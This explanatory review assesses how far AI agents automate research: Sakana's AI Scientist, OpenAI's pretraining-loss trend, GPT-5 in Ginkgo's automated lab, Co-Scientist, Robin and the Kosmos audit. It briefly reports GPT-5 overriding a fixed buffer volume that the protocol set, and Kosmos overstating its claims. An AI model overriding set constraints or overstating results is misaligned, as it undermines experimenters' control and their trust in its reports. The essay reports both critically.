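In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI set itself the broader goal of automating research from the idea to the finished paper. According to Jin and colleagues' summary, the first version of its AI Scientist generated ideas, wrote and ran the code, interpreted the results and wrote them up in a mostly automated loop. People supplied a working program for each topic as a starting point, and a language model reviewed the finished papers. The second version, in 2025, no longer needed those starting programs and searched through a tree of possible experiments.

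With the organisers' agreement, Sakana then submitted three papers generated by the second version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One paper, which reported that a training method had failed to help, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it as planned.

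The result is real but modest. Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger number that the system wrote, and workshops accept a much higher share of submissions than the main conference does. Sakana's own reviewers thought none of the three met the main conference's standard, and they found mistakes in the citations.

Outside researchers had already found worse problems in the first version of Sakana's system. Joeran Beel and colleagues ran it in 2025 and reported that five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors and that its literature search labelled well-known ideas as new. They still considered the system a notable advance, given that it produced papers for only a few dollars each. Sakana had acknowledged many of these weaknesses itself and expected better models to reduce them. *Nature* published an account of the project in 2026.

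Benchmark scores and acceptance by reviewers measure different things. A reviewer can recognise a worthwhile question but rarely reruns the code. The scoring programs in *Beyond Final Scores* ran all the code but could not measure whether the idea was interesting.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

All these experiments are small compared with the training of a leading model. Evidence about training at that scale has to come from the companies that do it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5.

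Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If a held-out text has $N$ tokens and the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i.$$

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. OpenAI measured the loss of its models on code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures follow the formula above, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the third model.

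In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually quickly in 2026, but it doesn't measure how much research AI did or how much faster research went. The ratio is large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models improved mainly through later stages of training.

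The loss does not measure the effects of those later stages. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason. Their losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report on a METR research note of 5 December, describes the reverse case, in which the loss breaks from its trend but two broad capability indices do not. METR tentatively explains this by suggesting that models differ in how well they use additional output.

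Measurement problems might explain some of the drop. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz is unsure whether the figures correct for this, but that change came long before 2026. The set of held-out code is also small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Data from Anthropic make an artefact less likely. The company released its own loss curve in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a large drop for an unreleased model from November.

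Even if the drop is entirely real, people may have caused most of it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In this account, when OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once and use previously unusable computing power. This would produce a sudden bend in the curve without any contribution from agents. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

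Better data could have the same effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The runs were small, and the period studied ends before the bend in OpenAI's curve. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a lower loss comes from code changes like those autoresearch makes.

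Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, like the one AI has already brought in mathematics. This suggests he doesn't think AI produced the drop in 2026.

To show that AI caused the improvement, OpenAI would have to publish which changes its agents proposed, how much each one lowered the loss at full scale, and how much computing and new data went into each model. METR has studied the question more directly at Anthropic, with access to internal information. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the public version of METR's report that Anthropic has probably already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation of research as a plausible cause. Agents could meet it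 by only writing code for experiments that people designed.

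## What changes when the experiment happens in a physical laboratory?

An agent that trains small language models can undo a bad change and run the experiment again within minutes. A laboratory experiment may take a day and uses up its samples, and a strange result may come from a faulty pipette rather than the biology. In 2026 several teams connected language models to laboratory robots. The models designed experiments and interpreted many of the results, but people still prepared the materials and often had to work out what had gone wrong.

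### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that GPT-5 cut the cost of making a protein by 40%, using an automated laboratory that belongs to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins without living cells. It starts with lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, and adds DNA that encodes the protein, along with salts, amino acids and sources of energy. The ingredients interact, so it is hard to predict which mixtures will work well. The aim was to reduce

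$$\text{cost per gram} = \frac{\text{cost per litre of mixture}}{\text{grams of protein per litre}},$$

so a recipe could improve either by using cheaper ingredients or by producing more protein.

The full study, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, explains how the loop worked. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. Each plate had room for 78 recipes in four wells each, plus controls and known amounts of the protein for calibration. Software checked the designs against a schema, a set of formal rules, and rejected those the laboratory could not run. For instance, each reagent had to be in stock, and the robots had to be able to dispense the requested volume. Some designs failed, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as needed.

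Robots then mixed the ingredients, moved the plates to an incubator and measured the result. The protein glows green, so a well's brightness shows roughly how much protein it contains. GPT-5 looked for patterns in the data, wrote a notebook entry and designed the next plates. A reaction usually took 20 hours, compared with five minutes for an autoresearch run, but the laboratory could test thousands of recipes in a round.

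The schema checked whether a design was possible, but not whether it made sense. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates, both after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed volume of buffer to make room for other reagents. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well, and no protein appeared. Two in 480 is a low rate, but both errors were obvious, and a subtler one could easily be mistaken for a poor recipe.

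For the first three rounds, the team also had another language model act as a principal investigator and score the designs. Some of the best recipes came from designs with high scores, and others came from designs with low scores.

### 29,527 recipes or 36,000?

The paper gives these figures for the six rounds:

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What people changed before or during the round |
|---|---|---|---|
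| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Adjusted the stock solutions so that robots could dispense them accurately |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | No major change |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Bought some of the extra reagents that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Supplied a new plasmid (the ring of DNA that encodes the protein), better lysate and more reagents; gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, fuller data and the previous record-holders' paper |
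| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria that experts had written |

The paper reports 29,527 recipes on 480 plates for the six rounds. It also gives the totals OpenAI announced, more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates, without explaining the difference. Both work out at about 62 recipes per plate, so the larger total probably includes around 100 plates from outside the six rounds, such as pilot runs or retests. The recipes in the table add up to only 28,008, also without explanation. None of this affects the main result, but 29,527 is the better figure for the search itself.

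### Where the saving came from

The previous record was a recipe that Olsen and colleagues published in August 2025. Smith and colleagues' figures make it possible to split both costs into parts, assuming that the reagent cost they report, $26 per gram, belongs to their cheapest recipe:

| | Previous record | Best recipe from the GPT-5 study |
|---|---|---|
| Lysate and DNA, per litre | about $1,530 | about $1,200 |
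| Everything else, per litre | about $145 | about $80 |
| Protein per litre | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA. GPT-5 did not choose those amounts, because Ginkgo's protocol fixed them for every well. Lysate made up 25% of the mixture, compared with 30% in the earlier record, and the DNA concentration was a little over half as high. These reductions account for roughly 40% to 50% of the fall in cost per gram, depending on the order in which one applies the changes.

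The rest came mainly from the higher yield, which was only partly due to GPT-5. It found recipes that worked well with less lysate, which is an achievement, but Ginkgo's staff had also improved the lysate and changed the plasmid. The cost calculation uses Olsen and colleagues' unit price for lysate, so it includes no added cost for any extra protein that the better lysate produced.

Performance jumped in round 3, when GPT-5 received its new tools and the earlier record-holders' paper. The plasmid and lysate changed at the same time, so it is unclear from the data which change mattered most. Smith and colleagues also took the old recipe's results from its publication. A fairer test would be to make both recipes side by side with the same lysate and plasmid. To measure what GPT-5 added, someone could then repeat the search with a conventional optimisation program instead of GPT-5.

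There is some evidence that GPT-5's knowledge of chemistry helped. Before it saw the earlier paper, it identified certain energy-carrying molecules as a major expense and suggested cheaper ingredients from which the lysate could make them. Several of those ingredients were central to Olsen and colleagues' recipe. GPT-5 had presumably learned about them from older research, but it chose them for a sensible reason.

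GPT-5's explanations of the results are less well supported. In round 5, recipes with the additive spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 without it. GPT-5 proposed that spermidine stabilises the machinery that makes proteins. But it also chose which recipes received spermidine, and it may have added it mostly to recipes that were already good. Comparing pairs of recipes that differ only in spermidine would show whether the additive raises the yield. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible but say more experiments are needed.

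The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people filled by hand. In the robots' plates, where less oxygen reaches the mixture, the same recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre, about a tenth as much. Another recipe was nearly as cheap in tubes, at $430, and made 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, although its replicates varied widely. The team also tried one of its recipes on 12 other proteins. A sensitive test detected nine of them, and six showed up on a standard gel, so other proteins may need their own searches.

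### What did the A-Lab make?

Ginkgo's instruments could measure success directly because the protein glows. It is harder to tell what a furnace has produced, as the developers of the A-Lab found after announcing their results in 2023. The A-Lab is an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days and described the 41 as novel.

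The targets were crystals that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software that had learned from published recipes chose the starting powders and a temperature, and robots mixed and heated them. An instrument then fired X-rays at the product, whose atoms scattered them into a pattern of peaks, and software compared this pattern with the one expected for the target. If the sample contained too little of the target, another program used the result to suggest a different recipe. The initial recipes, modelled on the literature, produced 35 of the 41 reported successes, and the revised recipes produced the other six.

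In 2024 a group that included Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They considered the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable, but their more basic objection concerned disorder. The calculations may predict a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, regularly arranged positions, while in a real sample the metals may be scattered at random over those positions. The X-ray pattern of the ordered version may differ only by a few weak extra peaks, and the disordered version is often a compound that chemists already know. The group thought this was probably true of two-thirds of the claimed successes.

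Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. This is a fair defence of the robots and the recipe software, but it doesn't support the claim of novelty. Like Adam's experiment on the gene YIL033C, the analysis showed that the data fitted the expected answer but didn't rule out a likely alternative.

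More recent descriptions are more modest. *Progress and Prospect of AI in ARPES Workflow* (2026), a review of the use of AI in a technique for studying electrons in solids, credits the A-Lab with making dozens of inorganic materials as powders but does not call them new. It says making single crystals and high-quality thin films remains an important challenge for autonomous laboratories.

### Semiconductors a single layer thick

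Google has tried its Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini, on thin films of this kind. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it to write recipes for chemical vapour deposition, in which hot gases react and leave a thin solid layer on a surface. The right temperatures and gas flows depend on the equipment, so a published recipe often needs adjusting. Co-Scientist adapted recipes to the laboratory's constraints in minutes, and the first attempt at each of three semiconductors (MoS₂, MoSe₂ and WS₂) produced a layer one molecule thick.

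Other laboratories had already grown all three materials, so this result concerns how quickly a laboratory can get a known process working. It would be more informative with a comparison, such as how many attempts an experienced researcher needs on the same equipment.

The second task was harder. MXenes are very thin, layered materials, usually made with hazardous etching chemicals. Co-Scientist designed a safer process for a semi-automated reactor, which produced a layered material that resembles a known MXene in important ways. Schmidgall and colleagues say that further experiments must confirm its atomic structure, which is a sensible caution after the A-Lab dispute. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that people led the materials work and gave 25 rounds of feedback before the reactor produced this material. The result is therefore weak evidence of what Co-Scientist could do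 alone.

Agents can work more independently once the sample exists. In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent brief instructions for measuring devices made from one or two layers of MoS₂. The agent planned the measurements, operated the instruments at very low temperatures, analysed the data and wrote a report, in campaigns lasting up to six days. Among other things, it determined how strongly an electron's spin affects its energy in a single layer. Electrical measurements suit an agent well because it can usually repeat them on the same device without using anything up.

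### Nine hypotheses about yeast

Ross King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has combined language models with the kind of logical reasoning that its earlier robots, Adam and Eve, used. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes how the new system studies baker's yeast.

A program searches about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, such as a group of mutants that are all sensitive to lithium. A statistical model then links these patterns to the amounts of amino acids inside the cells. These two steps, which don't use a language model, produced 1,933 hypotheses, for example that cells with more arginine resist lithium better. Language-model agents then turn a hypothesis into an experiment that the laboratory can run. Robots grow the yeast with and without the amino acid and the harmful substance, and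 instruments record its growth and measure the chemicals inside the cells.

Most experiments also included a different amino acid as a control. If adding arginine protects yeast, it might do so only because the cells have more food. That explanation would be more likely if the control amino acid protected the yeast equally well.

| Prediction | Result | Control amino acid |
|---|---|---|
| Arginine makes caffeine more harmful | As predicted | Smaller effect |
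| Glutamate makes spermine more harmful | As predicted | Made spermine less harmful |
| Aminoadipate protects against formic acid | As predicted | Did not have the same effect |
| Lysine makes very sugary conditions more harmful | Lysine protected the yeast | Smaller protective effect |
| Glutamate makes formic acid more harmful | Glutamate protected the yeast | Protected it far more |
| Glutamine protects against acetic acid | Glutamine made it more harmful | Similar harm |
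| Arginine protects against lithium | Little effect | Made lithium more harmful |
| Proline protects against lactic acid | Little effect | Made lactic acid more harmful |
| Proline makes formic acid more harmful | No sign of this in existing data | None needed |

The last test needed no new experiment because proline had been the control in the aminoadipate experiment, so the system could look up the results.

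Three predictions were right, three had the direction backwards, and the experiments found no clear effect for the other three. Where there was a clear effect, the system predicted its direction no better than chance, although six cases are too few to judge its accuracy. The experiments are more convincing than the predictions, because they found several interactions that biologists had apparently not reported before, including the one between arginine and caffeine.

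The controls prevented at least one misleading conclusion. Glutamate reduced the harm from formic acid, with strong statistical support, but alanine, the control, almost cancelled the acid's effect. The yeast's protection was therefore not specific to glutamate, as it would have seemed without the control.

Measurements inside the cells also showed that some of the reasoning was wrong even when the prediction was right. Glutamate made spermine more harmful, as predicted, but glutamate levels in the cells did not rise. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that the cells may have converted the glutamate into another substance that caused the effect. Of the nine hypotheses, only the one about arginine and caffeine had clear support for both steps, that adding the amino acid raises its level in the cell and that the higher level changes growth.

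The aminoadipate result came from a second pass through the loop. The system analysed chemical measurements from an earlier experiment with formic acid, ranked substances by how well they predicted growth, and tested the highest-ranked one the laboratory had. Aminoadipate gave partial protection, but it is itself highly toxic to yeast. When two poisons each stop most growth, their combined effect can look smaller than expected because there is little growth left to lose. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and the finding needs a follow-up at lower doses.

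The university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), is worded more confidently than these results justify. King is more careful in the same article, saying that people remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics.

### A false lead in a trough of dye

A control can also expose a fault in the equipment. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERID, Google's software for connecting agents to a liquid-handling robot. VERID keeps a digital twin of the robot's workspace, which tracks where everything is and how much liquid each container holds. Before the robot moves, VERID runs the agent's program on a copy of the twin and rejects steps that can't work, such as drawing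 liquid from an empty well.

In one test, the agent had to bring four food dyes to target concentrations. It planned to mix the dye by lowering all eight of the robot's pipette tips into a trough. VERID rejected the move because the tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long. The agent instead mixed with tips 1 to 7, leaving tip 8 outside the trough, and then took samples with all eight tips, four at a time.

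The samples from tip 8 contained 28% to 47% less dye than the others. The tip appeared faulty, and repeating the experiment would have supported that conclusion, because its samples would have contained less dye every time.

The agent stopped and designed a set of controls:

| Tips used to mix the dye | Reading from tip 1 | Reading from tip 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None, all eight dry | Normal, about 1.58 | Normal, about 1.58 |
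| 1 to 7 | High | 1.63 |
| 2 to 8 | 1.58 | 2.20 |

With dry tips, all eight gave nearly the same reading, so tip 8 worked. When the agent left tip 1 out of the mixing instead of tip 8, the apparent fault moved to tip 1. The tip that stayed dry was therefore the accurate one. Mixing had coated the insides of the other seven with concentrated dye, which later washed out and added about 4.9 microlitres to a 12-microlitre sample.

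This is good experimental reasoning, because swapping the tips distinguished between two explanations that fitted the original result equally well. A person had decided which problems were worth solving, but the agent diagnosed the fault itself. VERID's simulation could not have predicted the fault, because it tracks volumes and positions and does not model a film of dye inside a tip. The simulation had indirectly caused the problem by forcing the agent to leave one tip dry.

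The digital twin also helped when a communication fault interrupted the robot on the fourth dye of the same test. VERID had a record of the finished steps, so the agent could continue without repeating the first three dyes. A laboratory agent needs a reliable record of what the robot has already done because a harness can rebuild a lost sandbox from a recipe but can't return dispensed liquid to its tube.

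In another test, one agent's answer got worse as it ran more experiments. Agents had to identify mixtures of two dyes using only a camera and a limited supply of plates and tips. Over four rounds, this agent's error score rose from 247 to 307, where zero is perfect. It had been adding small amounts of concentrated dye, which were hard to measure out and too dark for the camera's red channel. The agent worked this out from inconsistencies in its own data and wrote notes for the next agent, which scored 58 after two rounds on a new set of mixtures. But in another pair of agents, which had to plan everything in a single round, the one with notes scored slightly worse than the one without, at 162 against 142. These comparisons are only suggestive, because there was one run of each kind and the mixtures differed in difficulty.

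All of VERID's tests used dye and water, which are cheap and make faults easy to see. Experiments with biological material can fail in other ways, since cells can die or clump together and enzymes can lose activity. Delley and colleagues have not yet shown that the system helps with a biological question.

### The faults that still call people in

Scientists learn much of their laboratory skill by practice and seldom write it down. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* gives the example of coaxing a cell line to grow, and argues that models lack this kind of knowledge even though they have learned a great deal from papers and textbooks.

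At Ginkgo, GPT-5's early notebook entries recorded that wells with the same recipe gave very different results, with a typical spread of over 40% of the average on some plates, but GPT-5 could not fix the problem. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand. They diluted some so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately, and changed others that tended to form solid particles. The typical spread fell to 17%. With four wells per recipe, this reduced the standard error of a recipe's average from about 20% to under 9%, so GPT-5 could detect much smaller improvements.

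When the laboratory was busy, plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for 30 hours instead of 20, which caused variation unrelated to the chemistry. From round 3, GPT-5 received the actual incubation times, along with the reagents' batch numbers and records of dispensing errors. Without the incubation times, it could have attributed the effect of a longer stay to the recipe.

In another of VERID's tests, the agent noticed a problem but a person found the cause. The robot was supposed to halve the concentration of a dye at each step, but for three of the four dyes it reduced it by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. Over ten steps, an error of that size leaves the dye about 25 times too strong. The agent suspected poor mixing, which was partly right. The operator then watched a video taken from the side of the transparent wells and saw that the pipette tips were reaching the bottom, where the dense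 dye had settled, so they carried too much of it forward. Some tips were also pressing against the floor of the well, which partly blocked them. The agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed how it mixed, and the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

People also do work that requires little scientific judgement. At Chalmers, they prepared stock solutions, occasionally carried plates between machines, and transferred files between computers that weren't on the same network. They also reviewed each proposed experiment for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues expect better robots and a better laboratory layout to remove the need to carry plates. They think agents could eventually take over the safety review by consulting databases of chemical hazards, but say this is still under development.

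## How reliable are the hypotheses and data analyses that agents hand to scientists?

Many research agents read papers or analyse data and then give scientists a hypothesis, which people test by experiment. Some of these hypotheses have held up well, but nobody knows what share do, because developers mostly publish the successes. There is better evidence on data analysis. In one audit, experts confirmed about 85% of an agent's statements about data but only 58% of its interpretations.

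### How Co-Scientist ranks its ideas

Google's Co-Scientist uses several agents to develop hypotheses for a research goal that a scientist writes (Google DeepMind, *Co-Scientist*, 2026). One agent proposes hypotheses based on the literature, another groups similar ones so that the search covers a range of ideas, and a third criticises each for errors and lack of novelty. A ranking agent then runs a tournament in which agents debate which of two hypotheses is better. Another agent combines and refines the winners to produce new entrants. The first ideas appear within 15 minutes, and the tournament can continue for days.

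The tournament is based on Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. In the standard version, a hypothesis with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After each debate, a hypothesis's rating changes by $K(S - E_A)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E_A$ is the probability of winning predicted from the two ratings, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. If the higher-rated hypothesis loses and $K$ is 32, its rating drops about 24 points.

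These ratings only compare hypotheses with one another, so one ranks first even if all of them are false. The judge is also a language model, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that debates, Elo tournaments and reviewer agents all amount to one model grading another. Co-Scientist spends most of its computing power checking claims against papers and databases, which should remove ideas that contradict known facts but can't show that a new idea is true.

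To find out whether a high rating predicts success, a laboratory would have to test some low-rated hypotheses too. In the Ginkgo study, some of the best protein recipes came from designs that a language model had scored low.

### Stolen tails

Co-Scientist's best-known success concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular bacteria and injects the DNA. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London studies cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria in their own shells but need tails from phages. Each phage infects only a narrow range of bacteria, yet cf-PICIs turn up in many species. After years of work, the team found that cf-PICI shells can attach to the tails of different phages.

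Before publishing this, the team put the question to Co-Scientist, and within two days its top-ranked hypothesis was the same idea. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and it didn't. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) presents the match as a sign that AI can be a "creative engine" in science.

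How impressive this is depends on what information the system received. The published study, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, says it was given "only minimal background information". Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that it was given the research question, the introduction and the reference list from the team's work. Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a repost of a New Scientist article, adds that the material included the team's own 2023 paper on how these elements steal phage tails.

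In 2023 the team thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. It later discovered that cf-PICI shells also pick up loose tails outside the cell, which lets them use many more kinds of tail. Co-Scientist therefore had access to the central idea and needed only to drop the same-cell restriction, which it may simply have failed to take into account. Penadés accepts that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and credits the system with combining them.

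That still seems to have been difficult. According to *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a post on the microbiology blog thinkmicrobe, the team gave the same information to seven other AI systems, including OpenAI's deep research tool, and none suggested that the shells interact with different tails. But the others answered in minutes, so Co-Scientist's advantage may have come from its extra computing time rather than its tournament.

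The test's description of the question may also hint at the answer. Someone who knows the answer will probably introduce the question differently from someone who is still stuck, and will cite papers that lead towards the answer. A stricter test would use a description that the team wrote before it solved the problem.

Google DeepMind suggests that the hypothesis would have saved the team years if they had had it at the start. It might have saved some time, but the team would still have had to run the experiments and choose this idea over four others that Penadés also found sensible. One of the four was new to him, and his laboratory is now working on it.

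### Two out of three, against none out of two

Scientists studying liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, tested Co-Scientist's suggestions after it made them, whereas in the Penadés case the experiments came before the hypothesis. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked it how chemical changes that switch genes on and off might contribute to scarring. It suggested blocking three proteins involved in such changes. Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who worked on the study, chose two others after reading the literature. The team then tested drugs targeting all five proteins in tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells.

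| Target | Who chose it | Drugs tested | Did they reduce scarring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | 1, the cancer drug vorinostat | Yes |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | 3 | Yes, all three |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | 1 | No, and it was toxic to the cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | No |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | No |

This was a comparison of targets, and Co-Scientist's three targets were tested with five drugs in total. People often describe it instead as two successes from the system's three drugs and none from the expert's two.

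The study is reasonable evidence that vorinostat and the BRD4 drugs reduce scarring in this tissue, but it is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses targets better than Peltz does. If two of the five targets work and both sides picked at random, Co-Scientist would have both working targets three times in ten, because three of the ten possible pairs lie entirely within its list. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 9% to 99% for Co-Scientist, which had two successes in three, and 0% to 84% for Peltz, who had none in two.

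The ideas were also less new than early publicity implied. In the article that Kowatek reposted, Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics says the suggested drugs were already well-established treatments for reducing scarring. Peltz replies that his own choices had even more evidence behind them and failed. EZH2 drugs had reduced scarring in two mouse models, so the experiment was still worth doing even though the literature contained hints about every target.

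Guan and colleagues added each drug at the same time as the protein that triggers scarring. This tests whether a drug prevents scars, but many patients already have them. They also point out that many promising treatments for liver fibrosis have later failed in clinical trials. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends claiming only that some of the system's suggestions held up in laboratory tests when experts guided the process.

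### Robin and ripasudil

An agent can also analyse the results of an experiment and suggest the next one. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that alternates with human experimenters in this way. The researchers prompted it with the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision.

Robin read 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease, and chose to look for drugs that help certain retinal cells swallow and clear debris. After reading about 400 more papers, it listed 30 existing drugs, which a language model ranked in a tournament. People tested the top five. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensitive retinal cells, but the team used fluorescent beads because those were available.

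A data-analysis agent called Finch then calculated how much each drug had increased bead uptake. Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, was one of the drugs that worked. Robin suggested measuring how this drug changes gene activity, and people did that experiment too. Robin also proposed a second set of drugs, and the team tested ten of them. The most effective was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

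Finch's analysis found that ripasudil increased the uptake of beads 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both indicate that the drug helped, but the size of the difference would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to pursue it. Scientists also disagree about which cells to exclude from such data, and Ghareeb and colleagues found that Finch's answers vary between runs. Robin can therefore run ten analyses and look for a consensus, which averages out random differences but doesn't correct a mistake that every run makes. Finch also relied heavily on experts to word its instructions.

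Robin's literature search had found an earlier paper in which Y-27632 improved debris clearance in human retinal cells, so the first success confirmed something partly known. But applying ripasudil to dry macular degeneration seems to have been new. Finding such connections can be valuable even when all the facts are already published. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug whose action was well understood by 2010. Researchers discovered only ten years later that the same action protects hearing.

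Ghareeb and colleagues go too far when they call ripasudil a "novel treatment" for macular degeneration. The cells in their experiment had three hours to take up plastic beads, while the disease develops over years. No results appear to have been published yet from patients who took ripasudil for it.

### Kosmos and its audit

Several of Robin's developers built Kosmos at the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and it works for up to 12 hours with no laboratory work between steps. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, attribute its long runs to a "structured world model", a shared record of the state of the research. In each cycle, Kosmos gives up to ten tasks to agents that analyse data or search the literature. It adds summaries of their results to the record, then uses the record to choose the next tasks.

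An average run involves about 200 of these agent tasks, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes reports that link every statement to the paper or code behind it.

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Expert scientists tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The percentages below are as published, and the counts are those that fit them.

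| Kind of statement | Confirmed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Hiding the original code was a good decision, because a reviewer who follows someone else's steps can easily repeat their mistakes. Other choices make the figures less certain. Three hand-picked reports may not be typical, and statements in one report can share an error. Experts could also answer "unsure" at first. If a statement was badly worded or incomplete, the team clarified it or supplied more information and asked again. As a result, experts may have confirmed some statements that a reader of the original report could not have. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so the true accuracy of interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from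 about a third to four-fifths.

Even so, the detailed examples are consistent with a gap between analysis and interpretation. In one run, Kosmos analysed brain chemistry in mice that researchers had cooled to protect them from injury. Its estimates for the 15 most affected substances matched an unpublished human analysis almost perfectly. It then concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. The data recorded how much of each substance was present but not how fast cells were making it, so they could not rule out that the brain was making new ones.

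In a study of heart scarring, Kosmos and human analysts again agreed closely, identifying 31 of the same 32 proteins. Kosmos also proposed, as an explanation, that a genetic variant disrupts a particular binding site, but current databases list no predicted binding site of that kind there.

Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance. Each of its discoveries comes with about 25 claims. At Kosmos's average accuracy, about five of those would be wrong. If a conclusion depends on one analysis and one interpretation, and their errors are independent, both will be right about half the time. Readers can trace every claim to its source, but they need expertise and time to find the wrong ones.

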